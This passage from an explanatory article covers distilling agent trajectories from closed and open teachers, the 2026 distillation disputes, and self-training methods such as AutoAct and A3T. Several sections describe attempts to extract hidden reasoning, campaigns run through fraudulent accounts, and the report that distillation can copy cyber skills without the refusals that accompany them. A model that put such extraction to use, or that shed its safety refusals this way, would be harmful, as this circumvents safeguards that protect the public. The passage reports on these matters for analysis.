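Owners have enforced these terms very unevenly. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open Olmo 3 model, recalls that American academics and open-model builders worried a great deal about the bans in 2022 and 2023. He wrote that by February 2026 no owner had acted against any of the smaller model builders. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distill each other's models. A university group that trains a small agent on a closed model's trajectories therefore runs little risk at the moment, but only because the owners choose not to enforce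 their terms against such groups.

### Retired models and datasets nobody can extend

OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025, and scheduled the original version's API shutdown for March 26, 2026. After a shutdown, developers can still use the trajectories they saved, but they can't collect more from the same teacher.

This matters for research as well as products. Zeng and colleagues found that filtering GPT-4's trajectories produced much better students. If OpenAI shut down the version Zeng and colleagues used, anyone who wanted to repeat the comparison with ten times as much data would need a different teacher. If the result changed, they couldn't tell whether the larger dataset or the new teacher caused it.

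Owners can also change what a model returns while they still sell access to it. Google at first showed users Gemini's reasoning, then quickly hid it. Lambert points out that prominent early research on reasoning had relied on that visible reasoning.

### Task data on the owner's servers

The owner of a closed teacher receives everything the agent reads. For a coding agent, that includes the contents of files and the output of commands, most of it sent many times. Masking the observations doesn't keep them private, because the developer only masks them later, when training the student. A company that wants an agent for confidential code, or a hospital that wants one for patient records, may not be able to use a closed teacher.

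Contracts limit what a closed model's owner can do with customers' data. Under the earlier *Business Terms*, OpenAI could use customers' content only to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies. It promised not to use the content to improve its services, and to delete it within 30 days of the contract's end unless the law required otherwise. Terms.Law, which compares the companies' contracts, interprets Anthropic's commercial terms as also ruling out training on customers' content. Anthropic does train on consumer chats unless the user opts out.

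To enforce a ban on distillation, a closed model's owner has to examine its customers' traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company used request metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Cloud companies that resell closed models offer more privacy. Amazon guarantees that its cloud service doesn't share inputs and outputs with the model's developer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats that guarantee as a problem because it can keep the developer from detecting distillation.

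### Summaries in place of reasoning

Closed models now write long reasoning traces before they act, but their owners mostly show users only a summary. In eWeek's *AI Model Distillation Explained*, Florian Tramèr, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, compares this to doing math homework with a book that gives only final answers, which is much harder to learn from than one that works through every step. Shen and colleagues' student lost 18 points when they removed the teacher's reasoning altogether, so a student trained on summaries should lose less.

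OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, includes an experiment on this. A teacher of the GPT-6 Astra class worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on the summaries that users see and another on the exact reasoning traces. Both copies then went through light reinforcement learning and took two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and similar software. The scores below are percentages from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

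| Test | Stage | Reasoning budget (weighted tokens) | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| ExploitBench | After | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 |

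With the largest budget, the exact traces were clearly better training data. But the student with only summaries still reached about three quarters of the final score of the student with exact traces on ExploitBench, and about four fifths on SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, it could do almost nothing until reinforcement learning, when it practiced on its own attempts. So a student's own practice can make up for much of what the owner hides, at least in this case.

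With a small token limit, the student trained on summaries did better than the one trained on exact traces. Perhaps the latter had learned to think at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI concludes that hiding the traces limits how much capability other models can gain from its own, and plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training procedures. For now the evidence covers one kind of student and one subject, and it comes from a company with a commercial reason to keep its traces hidden.

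Hidden traces also inconvenience customers who have no interest in distillation. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them to notice when an agent is going wrong. OpenAI's newest models also discard their stored reasoning if the harness changes an earlier part of the conversation, as many harnesses do on long tasks, for example by shortening old tool results. The model then has to redo its reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse, as 日本時事新聞 explains.

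### Outputs altered to teach badly

An owner can also make the visible text worse training data. In antidistillation sampling, the owner uses a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student. For each token $x$ that the teacher might write next, it estimates $\Delta(x)$, the amount by which the stand-in would get worse at a set of test problems if it trained on that token. It then samples the token from

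$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right),$$

where $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's normal probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes as usual. A higher $\lambda$ harms students more, but it also makes the answers worse for ordinary customers, because the teacher more often picks tokens it would normally have passed over. The text still reads plausibly, so a developer might notice only when the student fails to improve. The method probably slows distillation more than it stops it, since developers can adapt their training to it.

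In February 2026, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make its models' outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. In September, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) gave all American AI companies similar advice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), recommending that they "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then pay for data that trains a worse model, without ever learning why.

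### Access and the disputes of 2026

Some developers can't buy a closed teacher's output. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic's policy has explicitly stated since November 12, 2026 that the restriction covers any organization controlled or mostly owned by people or companies in an unsupported region. Since November 20, OpenAI has required approval for services that connect outsiders directly to its models.

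In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of violating its restrictions by generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and MiniMax mainly targeted the skills that agent trajectories teach, such as coding and tool use. Anthropic also says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

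In June, Anthropic also accused operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI alongside the first three companies. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had begun in July and attributed the core of it to people connected with Moonshot.

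Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because the accusers have mostly published conclusions without the underlying records. The advisory dates DeepSeek's activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek distilled. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, even though OpenAI itself had released that model's weights for anyone to download. These details don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason for caution about the specifics.

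The US government had already begun to act in the spring. According to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a bill on April 22 that would direct officials to identify and punish such campaigns. The next day, the White House promised in a memorandum to help American companies defend themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI say, based on their own assessments, that their defenses now work much better. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic also says its defenses block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, though 日本時事新聞 adds that Anthropic still charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to redesign their software. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of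 the time against GPT-6 Astra's original defenses and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### How much does the data matter?

The owners' main argument is that distillation can be unsafe, because a student can learn a dangerous skill from a teacher without also learning to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says that Zhipu (also called Z.AI), the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models in this way. CNAS adds that distillation saves Chinese companies computing power, which US export controls have made scarce for them. It also argues that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't put this much effort into distillation if it weren't worthwhile.

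That evidence is indirect, and CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Lambert doubts that the data is crucial. In Interconnects, he estimates that the 16 million exchanges held 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thinks a dataset of that size could meaningfully improve a model, but expects DeepSeek's small share to have had a negligible effect. Outputs from a stronger teacher sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model must learn from its own output, so another model's text can't replace most of that work.

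How much text the 16 million exchanges contain depends heavily on what counts as an exchange. If each exchange is one call in an agent's rollout, and a rollout takes 35 calls, as in the Claude coding data that Shen and colleagues analyzed, the exchanges make up about 460,000 rollouts. At 7,700 written tokens per rollout, also from that data, they would contain roughly 3.5 billion tokens of new text. This estimate is probably too low because newer models write more per call, but even the low end of Lambert's range is at least forty times as large. CNAS relies on Lambert's figures when it says that even a third of the exchanges would exceed DeepSeek-R1's whole fine-tuning dataset, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude." On the lower estimate, all 16 million exchanges would contain fewer tokens than that dataset.

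Even a small amount of data can help teach a model to act, though. Counted the same way, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 4,300 rollouts, and Shen and colleagues' student model gained 14 points on SWE-bench Verified after training on roughly 4,800 GLM trajectories. Lambert says that distillation can bring massive gains in a skill that a lab has no full pipeline to train. So the data probably matters a lot to a developer just starting on agents, and less to a large company that already runs its own reinforcement learning.

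### Open-weight teachers

Developers can avoid much of this by using an open-weight teacher, as Shen and colleagues did with GLM and Zhang, Ou and colleagues did with Kimi K3. If they download the weights and run the model themselves, nobody can retire it, change its outputs or close their account. They can also read its whole reasoning trace and all its token probabilities, and their task data stays on their own machines. Calling GLM through a provider's service can be cheaper, but, as with a closed model, it sends the task data to another company and lets that company control which versions stay available.

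The developer still needs a license that allows training on the teacher's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts distillation from an open model as authorized when the license is permissive. But Meta's license for Llama 2 forbade using the model's outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama 2 family. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT license, which allows almost any use. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the same license with an added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

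An open-weight teacher may also have learned from a closed one. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, some of what the Marathoner student learned came indirectly from Claude. The specific charge against Z.AI concerns data from GPT-5.5, which is newer than the GLM models that Shen and colleagues used. OpenAI's policy applies to its own users and doesn't mention people who download a model that someone else has trained on OpenAI's outputs. Such chains can be hard to trace. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes developers using a GPT model to make training data for a small document-reading model, which then produces a much larger dataset for other models.

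Developers also still depend on the teacher's owner for progress, because a student that has caught up with its teacher can't improve much more by imitation until a better teacher is released. If Chinese companies depend on American models as heavily as the agencies say, and the new defenses work as well as their makers say, open-weight teachers will improve more slowly. Moonshot or Zhipu could also keep the weights of its next model private, leaving developers with the last version they downloaded.

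## AutoAct: training an agent from a few examples and its own trajectories

A developer who trains an agent without a teacher model avoids all the conditions attached to a closed one. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *AutoAct* with agents that answer questions. They had in mind private personal assistants and sensitive company work, where it can be hard to collect many labeled questions or to rely on a closed model.

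The user supplies the name of a task, a short description and a few example questions with answers. AutoAct adds a library of 15 tools, including web search, Wikipedia lookup, image captioning and a Python interpreter. A single open-weight model then writes more questions and answers, chooses tools, attempts the questions, and learns from the attempts that reached the answers it had written.

### Writing the questions

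For HotpotQA, one of the user's examples asks which New York neighborhood contained the hotel where Arno Schmidt was executive chef (Manhattan). Another asks whether Shangri-La City and Ma'anshan are both in China (yes). The model gets a few such question-answer pairs and instructions to write new ones that cover many topics and require several steps of reasoning. A program discards badly formatted and duplicate pairs, then adds the rest to the pool it draws examples from for the next prompt.

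Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure in *Self-Instruct* to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions. They started with 175 tasks written by people and ended with 52,445 instructions. Each prompt contained eight examples, six written by people and two by the model. AutoAct instead draws its examples at random from the whole pool, so after a few rounds the model mostly imitates its own questions.

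Training on this data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early version of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which was trained on human annotations, scored 40.8. When one of the researchers checked 200 of GPT-3's examples, only 58% of the outputs were correct. Wang and colleagues argue that faulty outputs can still be useful, since most have the right format or are partly correct. AutoAct uses answers to decide which trajectories to keep, so wrong answers matter more there.

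Qiao and colleagues print some of the self-written questions. Unlike real HotpotQA questions, several need only one fact, such as the planet with the solar system's highest mountain (Mars) or the name of Mr. Darcy's estate in *Pride and Prejudice* (Pemberley). One science question is which of combustion, photosynthesis, respiration and electrolysis involves a transfer of electrons. All four do, but the recorded answer is electrolysis, so a rollout that chose combustion would count as a failure.

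### One question from start to finish

One of the paper's training examples is a question about which spacecraft was the first human-made object to land on the Moon, in 1969. The premise is false because the Soviet probe Luna 2 reached the Moon in 1959, ten years before Apollo 11.

Before attempting any questions, the model reads the tool library and picks three tools for the whole task. It then works through each question in the ReAct format, with instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot). Here is the trajectory for the Moon question, condensed and with some steps left out:

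| Stage | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Search the history of Moon landings | BingSearch[moon landing spacecraft] | Luna 2 was the first human-made object to touch the Moon, in 1959; Apollo 11 flew in July 1969 |
| Second step | Get more information about Apollo 11 | Retrieve[Apollo 11] | (omitted) |
| Answer | (omitted) | Finish[Apollo 11] | A request to reflect on the answer |
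| Reflection | The question asks for the first human-made object, so Luna 2 fits better | Reflect[wrong] | (none) |

Qiao and colleagues cut such trajectories into training data for three agents. An action consists of a tool's name and the parameters for it. At step $t$, call the thought $z_t$, the tool's name $m_t$, its parameters $u_t$ and the observation $o_t$. In Retrieve[Apollo 11], the name is "Retrieve" and the parameter is "Apollo 11". The history before step $t$ is

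$$h_t = (z_0, m_0, u_0, o_0, \dots, z_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

If $x$ stands for the question, its instructions and the chosen tools, the three agents produce

$$
\begin{aligned}
(z_t, m_t) &= f_{\text{plan}}(x, h_t),\\
u_t &= f_{\text{tool}}(x, h_t, z_t, m_t),\\
(z', v) &= f_{\text{reflect}}(x, h),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h$ is the full history up to a proposed answer, $z'$ is the thought in the reflection and $v$ is its verdict. From the second step of the Moon trajectory, the plan agent learns to write the thought and the word "Retrieve", and the tool agent learns to fill in "Apollo 11". The reflect agent learns to write the objection about Luna 2 and the verdict "wrong".

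All three agents are the same model, each with its own LoRA adapter. When the trained system gets a new question, the plan and tool agents take turns until they reach an answer, which the reflect agent reviews. If the reflect agent judges the answer wrong, the other two continue with its comments in their history.

### The filter compares the model with itself

Only trajectories with a reward of exactly 1 become training data. ScienceQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions, so the reward there is 1 for the right choice and 0 for any other. For HotpotQA, the reward is the F1 score, which measures how many words two answers share:

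$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$P$ is the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and $R$ is the share of words in the reference answer that also occur in the agent's. If the reference is "Apollo 11" and the agent answers "Apollo 11 spacecraft", then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1$ and $F_1 = 0.8$, so the filter rejects the trajectory.

The reference answer is the one the model wrote when it made up the question. The instructions for the project's code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *AutoAct*, confirm this. One script has the model write 800 questions with answers and saves them to a file. The next script takes its tasks from that file, and a third keeps 200 trajectories whose reward is 1. No step compares the recorded answers with an outside source, so the filter checks only whether a trajectory's answer agrees with the model's earlier answer, which could be wrong.

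Qiao and colleagues don't print the recorded answer to the Moon question. If it was "Apollo 11", the filter would accept a trajectory that ended with Apollo 11 and reject one in which the agent corrected its answer to Luna 2. The filter would do the opposite if the recorded answer was "Luna 2".

Agreement can still be good evidence of truth, depending on how often two wrong answers coincide. Let $a$ be the probability that the recorded answer is right, $b$ the probability that the rollout's answer is right, and $c$ the probability that two wrong answers are the same. If the two answers are right or wrong independently of each other, the share of kept trajectories with a true answer is

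$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)c}.$$

Suppose $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$. If two wrong answers match 5% of the time, 97% of the kept trajectories end in a correct answer, but if they match half the time, only 75% do. Random mistakes on open-ended questions rarely match, but here the same model gives both answers, so a misconception could easily affect both. The search results are the main safeguard because they come from outside the model.

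This filter favors easy questions, as do the filters on GPT-4's trajectories. The model can learn from the remaining trajectories how to use a search engine and when to stop, but it probably learns few new facts.

AutoAct's published code needs a paid key for Microsoft's Bing Search. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reported that Microsoft would decommission every existing instance of the service on August 11, 2025. Anyone who runs the code now has to replace the search tool, even though the model is still available.

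### Results on three models

Qiao and colleagues tested AutoAct on 300 HotpotQA questions, split equally among easy, medium and hard, and on 360 ScienceQA questions from three ranges of school grades. They trained AutoAct on 200 trajectories it had generated itself, and FireAct on 200 trajectories from GPT-4. The experiments finished within 16 hours on eight V100 GPUs.

The table gives F1 scores (multiplied by 100) for HotpotQA and the percentage of correct answers for ScienceQA. Reflexion is a prompting method in which the agent finds out whether its answer was right, reflects on any mistake and tries again.

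| Method | Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | Mistral-7B, ScienceQA | Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | Llama-2-13B, ScienceQA | Llama-2-70B, HotpotQA | Llama-2-70B, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (prompting only) | 29.24 | 61.39 | 24.17 | 58.06 | 36.83 | 65.56 |
| Reflexion (prompting only) | 34.72 | 67.50 | 36.70 | 68.33 | 43.33 | 73.89 |
| FireAct (200 GPT-4 trajectories) | 35.90 | 63.89 | 36.94 | 61.94 | 42.70 | 71.94 |
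| AutoAct (200 own trajectories) | 38.89 | 70.00 | 40.49 | 71.39 | 48.47 | 78.61 |

AutoAct came first in every column. With the 70B model it also beat GPT-3.5, which scored 44.70 and 72.22 without worked examples.

These scores are higher than a user would see. Because Reflexion uses the correct answers, Qiao and colleagues ran every other method twice and counted a question as solved if either run was correct, but a user wouldn't know which of the two answers to believe. This scoring also favors methods whose answers vary more between runs.

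With the 70B model, AutoAct beat FireAct by 5.77 points on HotpotQA and 6.67 on ScienceQA. On HotpotQA, it led by 6.1 points on easy questions, 8.7 on medium ones and 2.5 on hard ones. It averaged 4.6 to 5.0 rounds per question, not counting reflection, compared with 3.0 to 3.7 for FireAct. The extra rounds sometimes let AutoAct check an answer, but sometimes made the history so long that it drifted from the question.

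### Are the trajectories as good as GPT-4's?

AutoAct uses three agents and FireAct uses one, so AutoAct's lead doesn't answer this question. A closer comparison comes from an ablation in which Qiao and colleagues replaced the three agents with a single 70B model trained on all three agents' data. That model scored 42.81 on HotpotQA and 69.72 on ScienceQA, against FireAct's 42.70 and 71.94. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the 70B model's trajectories may be no worse than GPT-4's.

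With so few test questions, the scores are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to quantify the precision of such results. If two agents answer shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of the difference, treating the two samples as independent, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

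For ScienceQA this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6972 \times 0.3028 + 0.7194 \times 0.2806}{360}} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 points. F1 allows partial credit, so for HotpotQA the same formula gives an upper limit, which is 4.0 points.

| | HotpotQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent AutoAct minus FireAct | +0.11 | −2.22 |
| Standard error | at most 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 95% interval | −7.8 to +8.0 | −8.9 to +4.4 |

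Both differences are smaller than one standard error. The agents answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably narrow the intervals. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the standard errors would shrink by about 30%, but both differences would still be smaller than one standard error. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. The results are consistent with the two sets of trajectories being equally good, but also with self-made trajectories lowering the student's score by several points.

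FireAct was also at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues had found that Llama models learned little from 200 GPT-4 trajectories and needed about 500. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) separately tested fine-tuning on ChatGPT's trajectories. The fine-tuned agent scored 27.8 on HotpotQA with 162 trajectories, below the 32.0 of an agent that only had a prompt, and roughly matched that agent with 512.

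In *KnowAgent*, Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) trained FireAct on its usual 500 trajectories. Their Llama-2 scores for plain prompting are identical to those in the AutoAct paper, so the test questions were very probably the same. FireAct's 70B score on HotpotQA rose from 42.70 to 48.04, which is about the same as the score of AutoAct with three agents. The new score is 5.2 points above single-agent AutoAct, but even this gap is only about 1.3 standard errors.

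AutoAct was also at a disadvantage because it had to make up its own questions and answers, while FireAct trained on HotpotQA's questions, which came with reliable answers. Matching GPT-4's data under those conditions would be impressive. A direct test would have GPT-4 and the 70B model attempt the same questions, then train identical student models on equal numbers of successful trajectories from each.

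### Where the gains come from

The other ablations, also with the 70B model, help to separate what the model learned from itself from what the three-agent design contributed.

| Version | HotpotQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoAct | 48.47 | 78.61 |
| Without the reflect agent | 45.66 | 75.28 |
| One model trained on all the data | 42.81 | 69.72 |
| Three agents without fine-tuning | 32.84 | 61.94 |
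| Fine-tuning on unfiltered trajectories | 32.51 | 59.17 |

Splitting the work among three agents added 5.66 points on HotpotQA and 8.89 on ScienceQA, which is about as much as AutoAct's whole lead over FireAct, or more. Qiao and colleagues didn't train three agents on GPT-4's trajectories, though doing so might have gained just as much. Dividing the work further, by giving each tool its own agent, worked less well than using a single tool agent, and sometimes less well than having one model do everything.

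Fine-tuning raised the three-agent system's score by about 16 points on each benchmark. Part of this gain probably came from learning the format, since the untrained agents had no worked examples and scored lower than an ordinary ReAct agent with two examples in its prompt. The ReAct agent scored 36.83 on HotpotQA and 65.56 on ScienceQA, and the single fine-tuned model scored 6.0 and 4.2 points higher.

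Training without the filter gave no measurable benefit. Qiao and colleagues conclude that it is worse than no fine-tuning, but the two versions differ by only 0.33 and 2.77 points, well within sampling error. The model improved only when a filter separated its better attempts from its worse ones, and checking for agreement with its own recorded answers was enough to do that. The paper doesn't compare this filter with one based on true answers, so it is unknown how much more that would have helped.

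The reflect agent contributed the least, about three points. Qiao and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was overconfident and usually noticed only obvious formatting errors or heavy repetition. Such a model can't produce many examples of catching subtle mistakes, so training on its own data can't improve that skill much.

More data didn't fix these problems. Scores for the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama models leveled off after about 200 self-synthesized trajectories. Qiao and colleagues suspect that self-instruct soon runs out of knowledge to draw from the model, and that new questions increasingly resemble earlier ones even after duplicates are removed. Scores also leveled off when smaller models trained on trajectories from larger ones, so the cause may lie more in the questions than in the solutions. Generating 2,000 trajectories this way would therefore add little over the first 200 unless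 the questions became more varied.

The 7B model did better with the 13B model's trajectories than with its own, and better still with the 70B model's. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the strength of the model generating the trajectories matters. It also weakens the case for self-synthesis for small models, because a developer who can run a 70B model can use it as the teacher. Self-synthesis was more useful for the 70B model because there was no larger Llama 2 model for it to learn from.

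### KnowAgent brings back real questions

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering, that self-instruct adds limited knowledge, and that they trained for a single round instead of using the improved model to generate new data. In KnowAgent, some of the same researchers at Zhejiang University, working with Ant Group, added ALFWorld's household tasks and a second round of training.

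KnowAgent also drops the self-written questions and instead samples 500 training questions from HotpotQA and 85 tasks from each of ALFWorld's six categories. The model still writes its own trajectories, but the filter now checks their results against the dataset's answers or the simulator's outcome. If the model solves the same task in both rounds, the pipeline keeps the shorter solution. On HotpotQA, this leaves fewer than 300 trajectories per round.

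Zhu and colleagues also put rules about the order of actions into the prompt. In HotpotQA, for example, the agent may not start with *lookup*, because it has no page to look in yet. In ALFWorld, it has to go to a closed container before opening it. GPT-4 drafted these rules from information supplied by experts, and people then refined them. People had to be involved, since the 13B model scored 25.72 on HotpotQA with rules distilled from GPT-4 and 39.26 with human-made ones.

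| Model | FireAct, HotpotQA | KnowAgent, HotpotQA | FireAct, ALFWorld (unseen) | KnowAgent, ALFWorld (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.13 | 33.47 | 25.38 | 29.35 |
| Llama-2-13B | 38.26 | 39.26 | 50.37 | 58.71 |
| Llama-2-70B | 48.04 | 48.14 | 77.61 | 78.36 |

The HotpotQA differences are far too small to distinguish from chance with 300 questions. The largest gap in the table, 8.3 points on ALFWorld with the 13B model, is about 1.4 standard errors on 134 tasks. KnowAgent therefore does about as well on HotpotQA as FireAct with 500 GPT-4 trajectories, and this time both methods use one agent. But KnowAgent has human-made rules that FireAct lacks, and without fine-tuning, those rules raised the 13B model's score on the unseen ALFWorld tasks from 9.70% to 38.06%.

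Self-training saved little computing time. For the 7B model on ALFWorld, KnowAgent's two rounds of self-training took about 40 hours, while training FireAct on roughly 710 GPT-4 trajectories took about 50.

### Self-written questions in 2026

Recent search agents again write their own questions, now with reinforcement learning. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions with answers and a solver tries to answer them. Both start from the same base model, with no human-written questions or demonstrations, and a search engine is their only source of outside knowledge. The proposer's reward depends on how many of the solver's attempts succeed, since the solver learns little from a question it always or never gets right. This reward encourages harder questions as the solver improves, which AutoAct's fixed prompt didn't do.

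The solver still has to agree with the proposer. If $y$ is the proposer's answer and $\hat{y}$ the solver's, the solver's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{I}(y = \hat{y})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. *Dr. Free* (2026) changes what the proposer reads and how it earns its reward, but keeps this one. As in AutoAct, a solver that finds the truth earns nothing if the recorded answer is false.

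Other projects reduce the risk by basing questions on outside material. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) has the proposer follow recorded relations between people, places and things, which makes unanswerable or incoherent questions less likely as the difficulty rises. In *SearchMaster* (2026), one model plays both roles and starts each question from a real document, while a verifier that stays fixed during training judges the answers. An article on Luna 2, for example, would have supplied the correct year for the Moon question.

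## Getting successful trajectories from a model that often fails

AutoAct's model learned only from questions it had already managed to answer. Every pipeline without a teacher has this problem, because a task that the model never solves adds nothing to the training data. If each rollout on a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

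The table applies this to an imaginary pool of 400 tasks, with 100 at each success rate and 16 rollouts per task.

| Success rate ($p$) | Chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts | Expected successes from 100 tasks | Rollouts per task for a 95% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | 800 | 5 |
| 5% | 56% | 80 | 59 |
| 1% | 15% | 16 | 299 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | no number is enough |

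A developer who kept every success would have 896 trajectories, 89% of them from the easiest tasks. Keeping one success per task would lower that share to 58%, but the 1% tasks would still supply less than a tenth of the data.

Success rates vary more between tasks than a low average suggests. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) ran the open model Llama-3.1-8B four times on each task in a simulated customer-service job for an online store. It succeeded in 8.9% of attempts. If every task had that success rate, the model would have solved 31% of the tasks at least once, but it solved only 15.7%, succeeding on those in an average of 2.3 of the four attempts. Extra rollouts on such a pool mostly produce more successful trajectories for the tasks the model already finds easy.

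### Taking random actions and explaining them afterwards

A model that fails a task 16 times may well have made the same mistake 16 times. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *ReAct Meets ActRe*, break the pattern with random actions. This creates a difficulty for the ReAct format, in which a thought comes before each action, because nobody had a reason for a random action. Their method, A3T, writes the reason afterwards:

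1. The agent attempts a task on its own. If it fails, the pipeline runs the task again, 40 times in ALFWorld and 20 times in WebShop.
2. At about half the steps in these new runs, the pipeline picks an action at random instead of letting the agent choose.
3. A model with a separate prompt, called ActRe, reads the history and the random action and writes a thought that would justify it.
4. The pipeline puts the thought in front of the action, so the record looks like an ordinary ReAct trajectory, and the run continues.
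5. The environment's reward determines which of the new runs to keep.

Suppose an agent fails because it never chooses one necessary action out of 20 available. If it picks actions at random half the time, its chance of taking the necessary action at the right moment in a single run is 1/2 × 1/20, or 2.5%. Over 40 runs, the chance that it does so at least once is 64%. If the agent is missing two such actions, the chance that at least one of the 40 runs includes both drops to about 2.5%. These figures are optimistic because other random actions can ruin the run.

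Yang and colleagues repeated the cycle over several rounds, training Mistral-7B in each round on all the data collected so far. Round 0 used trajectories without random actions. All figures are percentages.

| Round | ALFWorld training tasks with a success | ALFWorld unseen test tasks solved | WebShop training tasks with a success | WebShop test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 86 | 40.0 | 45.4 |
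| 1 | 99 | 94 | 61.1 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 96 | 69.4 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 95 | 73.9 | 49.0 |

On ALFWorld, random actions eventually solved every training task. The best single agent solved 96% of the test tasks. Yang and colleagues also report 100% on the test tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent from any of the four rounds solved it.

The coverage limit is clearer in WebShop, where 26% of the training tasks still had no success after three rounds of extra attempts. When Yang and colleagues trained only on successes in round 1, including the new ones, the agent solved 45.6% of the test tasks, practically the same as in round 0. It reached 49.0% only when training also made the failed runs less likely, and with 500 test tasks that gain is barely more than one standard error.

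The "training data autonomy" in the paper's subtitle means autonomy from human annotators. GPT-3.5 still wrote all the trajectories for round 0, so the 86% on ALFWorld comes from ordinary distillation. GPT-3.5 also wrote the reason for every random action in the later rounds. Mistral-7B wrote only the thoughts for the actions it chose itself, so most of the successful trajectories contain text from both models.

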